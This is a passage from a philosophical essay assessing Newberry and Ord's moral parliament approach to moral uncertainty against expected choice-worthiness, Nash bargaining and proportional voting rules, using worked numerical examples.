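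Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that Nash bargaining is vulnerable to fanaticism, because the result depends on the no-deal outcome. If that outcome is far worse for the likelier theory than any other option, the likelier theory's bargaining position is so weak that a theory with 1% credence can secure the option it prefers. With two options, the parliament avoids this problem because its no-deal outcome is a lottery between them, and the lottery's value always lies between the values of the two options. But Newberry and Ord let delegates propose new options, and they leave open whether a small party may propose something the others dread in order to win concessions.

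In this example, which is not in their report, a single delegate makes such a threat. T1 has 99 delegates and T2 has one. Option A is worth 10 on T1 and 1 on T2, and option B is worth 1 on T1 and 10 on T2. T2's delegate proposes a third option, D, worth −1,000,000 on T1 and 1 on T2, and threatens to vote for it. Carrying out the threat would lower T1's expected value from 9.91 to about −9,990, but T2's only from 1.09 to 1. If the parties bargain from there, the Nash solution gives every vote to B, so the delegate of a theory with 1% credence dictates the decision by exploiting what is at stake on the other theory.

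The fixed no-deal outcome that Kaczmarek and colleagues use would block this threat, but not if T2 sincerely ranks D first. Suppose D is worth 11 on T2. The delegate's vote for D is then honest, and T1's delegates still concede B to prevent that vote. Newberry and Ord count such concessions as an advantage of proportional chances voting, since they leave "no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". But D, with one vote, could never have won the plurality count, so the person ends up with B for no benefit, although she is 99% sure that A is better. Newberry and Ord could keep D off the agenda, since they want common sense to determine the motions, but they would need a rule for when to refuse a sincere proposal.

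### Compromise and straight lines

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament's resistance to fanaticism counts in its favour. They plot options on a diagram by their choice-worthiness on two theories, T1 and T2. Option A is excellent on T1 and "barely conscionable" on T2, and option B is the reverse. They have a strong intuition that neither is acceptable, and that an option which both theories consider at least somewhat choice-worthy would be more appropriate. They shade the region of the diagram where such compromises lie.

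MEC has trouble selecting them. Let p be the credence in T1 and k the exchange rate that converts T2's units into T1's. An option worth u₁ on T1 and u₂ on T2 then has a total value of p × u₁ + (1 − p) × k × u₂. Options with equal totals lie on a straight line, and changing p or k changes only the line's slope. To find MEC's choice, one slides the line in from the top right of the diagram until it touches an option. At most slopes it touches A or B first, and it never touches an option below the line joining A and B first.

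Newberry and Ord give no numbers, but we can test the argument with an example. Suppose option A is worth 10 on theory T1 and 1 on theory T2, option B is worth 1 on T1 and 10 on T2, and option C is worth 6 on both. If the theories share a unit and p is the credence in T1, the expected values are 1 + 9p for A, 10 − 9p for B, and 6 for C. MEC therefore selects C only if p is between about 44% and 56%. If T2's points count double, the range moves to between about 62% and 71% but stays narrow. A parliament that uses the symmetric Nash solution (one bargainer per theory) and a plurality count selects C when p is between about 25% and 75%, whatever the exchange rate between the theories' units. If each delegate bargains separately, the range is about 26% to 74%.

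Newberry and Ord are therefore right that their parliament reaches this compromise much more often. But most of the difference comes from the plurality count. The delegates put all their votes on C only if the credence in T1 is between about 49.4% and 50.6%, which is narrower than the range in which MEC chooses C. Outside that range, they agree to split their votes, and the option with the most votes wins. At 74% credence in T1, for example, symmetric bargaining gives C 53 votes and A 47, so C wins.

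Now suppose C is worth 5 on both theories. Its values add up to 10, while those of A, B and every lottery between them, including the no-deal lottery, add up to 11. Any deal that gives votes to C therefore leaves at least one side worse off than with no deal. So the delegates vote for A or B, and the larger side wins.

This matters because Newberry and Ord say that at least some parliaments are formally distinct from every version of MEC, namely those that can recommend options below the line or make it easier to reach compromises above it. With two theories that value lotteries by expected value, their preferred parliament can never recommend an option below the line, but a different one could. If the delegates bargained without lotteries, starting from the worst result for each theory, C would have the highest Nash product, at 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 9 × 0 = 0 for both A and B. With lotteries,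 an even chance of A or B has a higher product than C, at 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, and proportional chances voting is a lottery as far as the delegates know.

If a theory ranks gambles by expected value, the numbers it assigns to outcomes already reflect how much it disfavours bad ones. So even if an outcome worth 1 is barely conscionable, that is not an extra reason to prefer C to an even chance of A or B. A theory that preferred C would have to give it more than 5.5.

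### Should a method favour compromise?

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of the Nash solution, the best option has the highest credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the theories' gains. Because a logarithm rises more slowly as gains increase, a further gain counts for less on a theory that is already doing well. This favours options with reasonably high expected value on every theory, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that such a built-in preference for compromise is desirable.

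Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare MEC with the Nash approach using the case of James, who has a fixed sum to give and is torn between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. Many people in his position are strongly inclined to split the money. If each theory's value rises in proportion to the money its charity receives, MEC never ranks a split above both of the options that give everything to one charity, while the Nash approach can recommend splitting in proportion to James's credences. But the Nash approach ranks the split no higher than tossing a weighted coin to decide which charity gets the entire sum, because both give each theory the same expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would generally be as happy to toss the coin. They conclude that MEC handles the case better, because either the benefits of giving to each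 charity diminish as it receives more, in which case MEC can also recommend a split, or splitting isn't really preferable.

The case also poses a problem for Newberry and Ord, because their parliament fails to compromise where many people feel strongly that James should. Suppose 60 of James's delegates favour the poverty charity and 40 favour the animal charity. A 60–40 split of the money is worth exactly as much to each side as the no-deal lottery, so neither side gains by negotiating one. The delegates vote for their favourites, and the plurality count sends all the money to the poverty charity. This happens because the delegates own votes rather than money, unlike the representatives in Kaczmarek and colleagues' model.

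## Is the parliament's advice consistent, and is the method fully specified?

Newberry and Ord themselves raise the objection that a parliament's decisions can go in a circle. In their example, a person divides her credence equally among three theories. T1 ranks option A first, B second and C third. T2 ranks them B, C, A, and T3 ranks them C, A, B. If she has to choose between A and B, the delegates for T1 and T3 vote for A, which wins with two thirds of the votes. In the same way, T1 and T2 give B a two-thirds win over C, and T2 and T3 give C a two-thirds win over A. If all three options are available, each gets a third of the votes and no option wins.

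This is the Condorcet paradox. The delegates can't resolve it by negotiating, since they again have nothing to trade. A participant in the 2014 LessWrong thread sketched the same argument, having already proved a similar result for other procedures with Ord and MacAskill. He took it as support for the proposal that the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up.

The cycle depends on the plurality count, which turns each two-thirds majority into a definite verdict. A real lottery would give A a two-thirds chance against B, B the same chance against C, and C the same chance against A, but it would not rank any option as more appropriate than another. Newberry and Ord point out that My Favourite Option produces the same cycle. My Favourite Theory doesn't, because it takes every verdict from one theory.

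Circular verdicts can leave a person worse off according to every theory she believes in. Suppose she has A and can swap it for C by paying a small fee. Two thirds of her delegates approve. Two thirds also approve paying to swap C for B, and then B for A. She ends up with A again and has paid three fees.

### Losing on every theory

A series of separate votes can have this effect even without a circle. Newberry and Ord describe the problem without numbers, so this example is not theirs. A person with a third of her credence in each of three theories faces three yes-or-no decisions. A "no" is always worth 0.

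| Decision | Value of "yes" on T1 | Value of "yes" on T2 | Value of "yes" on T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| "Yes" to all three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Two thirds of the delegates vote "yes" each time, so she ends up at −8 on every theory, whereas three "no" votes would have left her at 0. Decision theorists call such a sequence dominated, because another available sequence is better on every theory.

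If the three decisions came up as one motion, the delegates would avoid this, because each theory's delegates would give up two small gains to escape one large loss. Without a deal, each theory's expected value from the lottery is about −5.3, and the Nash solution is to vote no on all three.

Gustafsson's case against My Favourite Theory also applies to the parliament. Once a new argument raises the person's credence in one theory to 60%, that theory's 60 delegates outvote the 40 who would prefer the safe option. If the delegates had decided beforehand, when each side had half the seats, they would have agreed on the safe option, because it was worth 4 to each side and a lottery between the two sides' preferred plans was worth only 3.7.

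### How large should a motion be?

Larger motions waste less, and a single motion covering every choice in a person's life would waste nothing, but nobody could work out how the delegates would vote on it. Newberry and Ord therefore face a dilemma, because narrow motions can produce dominated sequences and an all-inclusive motion gives "little or no practical guidance". They compare it to the choice defenders of MEC face between normalising over one decision and over all possible options.

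Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament. A person should do so when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined, as they are in the cases philosophers usually discuss. They concede that if the parliament is the right approach, it may be right to use it for every decision, and that this would be very difficult in practice. Kira can use common sense to see that her choice of dinner is worth some thought, but not to settle whether the motion is tonight's dinner or her diet. Newberry and Ord mention both as possible motions without choosing between them.

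Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same objection to Nash bargaining and call it the problem of small worlds. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism (T1) and a common-sense morality (T2). On T1, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but the choice of charity matters far more. On T2, the homeless charity is slightly better, but killing is far worse than letting die. The table gives the value of each combination on T1 and then on T2.

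| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate problems, then under Nash bargaining she should toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one problem with four options, she should let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the separate votes would be tied. But if T1 had one more delegate, the 51 delegates who think killing is slightly better would outvote the 49 who think it is far worse, and Jenny would kill someone. With a single motion, all 100 delegates would agree to let two die.

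Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable method should give the same advice under many different ways of dividing up a person's decisions, since no one can consider them all together and no smaller grouping is privileged. MEC meets this condition if the issues are separable on each theory. Measured in a shared unit, letting two die loses 1 on T1 and gains 19 on T2, while reducing extinction risk gains 19 on T1 and loses 1 on T2. Jenny therefore makes the same two choices whether she considers them together or separately. But Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the normalised version of MEC also has a small-worlds problem. Normalising over two options makes the difference between them equally large on every theory, so the choice depends only on her credence in the theories that favour each option.

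Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the size of the problem need not be arbitrary. A theory of moral uncertainty is for someone trying to decide what to do, so her options are the plans she can decide on at that moment, a view they call decisionism. Almost nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, but almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations. Jenny should therefore let two die and reduce extinction risk.

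This is a better rule than Newberry and Ord's appeal to common sense, and their parliament could adopt it. But it helps only with decisions a person can foresee. If Jenny doesn't hear about the $1 million until a week after the emergency, her delegates will have already voted on the killing with nothing to trade. Under this rule, what is appropriate also depends on how far ahead someone can plan, so two people with the same credences and prospects could get different advice. A plan may also have to hold after the person's credences change, and Newberry and Ord list when to repeal a policy as an open question.

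The small-worlds problem was one of two reasons Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in their 2019 draft, tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude more mildly that bargaining is neither obviously better than MEC, contrary to what many supporters of the parliament may have hoped, nor clearly worse.

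### Keeping count across decisions

Voting rules that take account of earlier decisions could achieve some of what a larger motion would. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study groups that make many decisions in a row and suggest that such rules could simulate the bargaining in a moral parliament. In each round, every voter approves some of the options. The aim is that a group with 40% of the voters gets its way in about 40% of the rounds if its members agree in every round.

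One of their rules, Proportional Approval Voting, scores each possible series of decisions across all the rounds. A voter adds 1 point for the first decision she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, so satisfying someone who has already won often counts for less. Suppose 60 delegates and 40 delegates disagree on ten yes-or-no motions. If each motion were decided separately by plurality, the larger side would win all ten. Proportional Approval Voting gives it six and the smaller side four, without negotiation or binding deals. This rule requires all the preferences in advance. Another rule, Sequential Phragmén, decides round by round and still gives groups a weaker guarantee of proportionality, so a person could use it without foreseeing her future choices.

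But Chandak and colleagues count only how many decisions each voter approves, not how much each decision matters to her. In the three-decision example, three yeses give every delegate the outcome she prefers on two decisions, and three noes do so on only one. With 99 delegates, Proportional Approval Voting gives the three yeses 148.5 points and the three noes 99, and no other combination scores more than 126.5. It therefore selects the three yeses, which together are worth −8 on every theory. These rules would protect a minority from losing every time, but they can't replace a negotiation over stakes.

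### Is inconsistency the price of avoiding fanaticism?

Newberry and Ord defend the parliament by arguing that any method that avoids fanaticism almost has to be inconsistent. They rely on a result about factual uncertainty from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) develops it with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

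Every theory of how to value gambles must respond in at least one of three ways. It can be reckless, and recommend giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. It can be timid, and permit refusing some swap because of the slight loss of probability, however large the new prize. Or it can deny transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. A theory that counts each swap as an improvement and accepts transitivity must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

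Beckstead and Thomas apply this to uncertainty about which theory of value is true. Suppose that each theory the person believes possible ranks gambles by expected utility, that her own preferences do so too, and that she prefers one option to another whenever every theory rates it at least as highly and one rates it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

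u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Because all the weights are positive, if one theory sets no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, however small that theory's weight, and the person's own preferences are reckless. Changing the exchange rates alters only the weights, so it can't prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas say that one could reasonably take the result as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty, which supports Newberry and Ord's case against MEC.

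It doesn't excuse the circle, however, because a method needs only one of the three faults, and Newberry and Ord's parliament already has something very like timidity. On a motion with two options and no other business, 51 delegates with a trivial preference defeat 49 who see a catastrophe. In a larger parliament, the gap in credence can be arbitrarily small, and raising the stakes for the losing side still won't change the result. My Favourite Theory is timid in the same way, yet it isn't fanatical and doesn't go in circles. Newberry and Ord's own example of a circle comes from deciding between pairs of options by majority, which the parliament could in principle stop doing. The example doesn't involve tiny credences or enormous stakes. In a footnote, they suggest that timid approaches to moral uncertainty may be worth exploring.

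### Does the parliament need a theory of ideal government?

Defenders of MEC can borrow their method from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that politics has no comparable theory. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one important defect. Fully specifying the moral parliament might therefore be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. Newberry and Ord add that this would not surprise Plato, who compared justice in the soul to justice in the state. They consider the difficulty a challenge to overcome rather than a decisive objection.

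The comparison exaggerates the difficulty in one way, since imaginary delegates need no police or salaries, can't take bribes, and can be stipulated to be honest. But many of the other rules affect the result, including whether deals bind, which threats are allowed, who may add an option, and how much a single motion covers. Neither expected utility theory nor the idea of a parliament helps choose these rules.

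Newberry and Ord still think the parliament may be easier to use than MEC. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which defines the appropriate choice, from a decision procedure, which helps a person find it. Even if MEC were the better criterion, they argue, someone who imagined a debate among her delegates might come closer to the appropriate choice than someone who tried to calculate expected choice-worthiness. They give no evidence for this, and it is unclear how she would know whether she had imagined the debate correctly when the parliament's rules are not fully specified.

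### A framework for every method

Newberry and Ord also present the parliament's flexibility as a strength, because the framework can describe its rivals. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. The problem of how to count theories then becomes one of how to sort delegates into parties. My Favourite Option is a parliament that uses approval voting, and MEC is one that uses range voting, in which each delegate gives every option a score and the highest total wins. Delegates in these last two parliaments may not make deals or vote strategically.

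Kira's dinner shows why approval voting matches My Favourite Option. If each delegate approves every dish her theory permits, the pork pie gets 40 approvals, the linguine 50 and the curry 30, the same numbers as the percentages that My Favourite Option compares.

Range voting matches MEC for a similar reason. If nᵢ of N delegates represent theory i, and that theory gives option a the value uᵢ(a), the option's total score is the sum of nᵢ × uᵢ(a). Since nᵢ is N times the credence in the theory, this total is N times the option's expected choice-worthiness, so both methods rank the options the same way. In Baker's example of the embarrassing truth, with one Kantian delegate and two utilitarians, honesty scores 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 and lying scores −100 + 2 + 2 = −96. Dividing by three gives 4 and −32, the same figures as before.

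The problem of exchange rates reappears in the rules for filling in the ballot. Newberry and Ord mention that delegates could report their scores honestly on a common scale, or could each be required to give 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best. Under the 0-to-1 rule, the Kantian gives honesty 1 and lying 0, while the two utilitarians do the reverse, so lying now wins by two points to one.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this flexibility could count against their approach, because if a parliament can reproduce every method, the parliament adds little. They hope the framework will make the methods easier to compare and let philosophers use results from political theory. They leave open whether it can accommodate every plausible method. If it can, the instruction to do what one's moral parliament endorses excludes nothing until someone chooses the voting rules. The advantages they claim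 for their own version come largely from negotiation, which the parliamentary versions of My Favourite Option and MEC forbid.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online Moral Parliament Tool that shows how much the outcome depends on the parliament's rules. Users assign delegates to worldviews, which combine moral theories with attitudes to risk, and choose from 19 hypothetical charitable projects. They then pick a method for dividing the money, such as My Favourite Theory, MEC, approval voting or Nash bargaining.

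The team used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their resources. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The team gave this parliament nine projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes, and kept the delegates and their values the same for each decision method. My Favourite Theory strongly favoured the projects against catastrophes. MEC divided the money between shrimp welfare and a project on AI, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money across several causes, while Nash bargaining and a version of the moral marketplace spread it most widely.

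Rethink Priorities concludes that the choice of method matters a lot, and that people who are unsure about morality must also be unsure about methods. A parliament can't settle the uncertainty about methods by itself, because the delegates would need a voting rule before they could vote on which rule to use.

A list of requirements could settle the question, but Newberry and Ord never drew one up, although their conclusion counts it among the directions they have sketched. The omission matters more for them than for a defender of MEC, because they offer a family of methods and need some basis for choosing among them.
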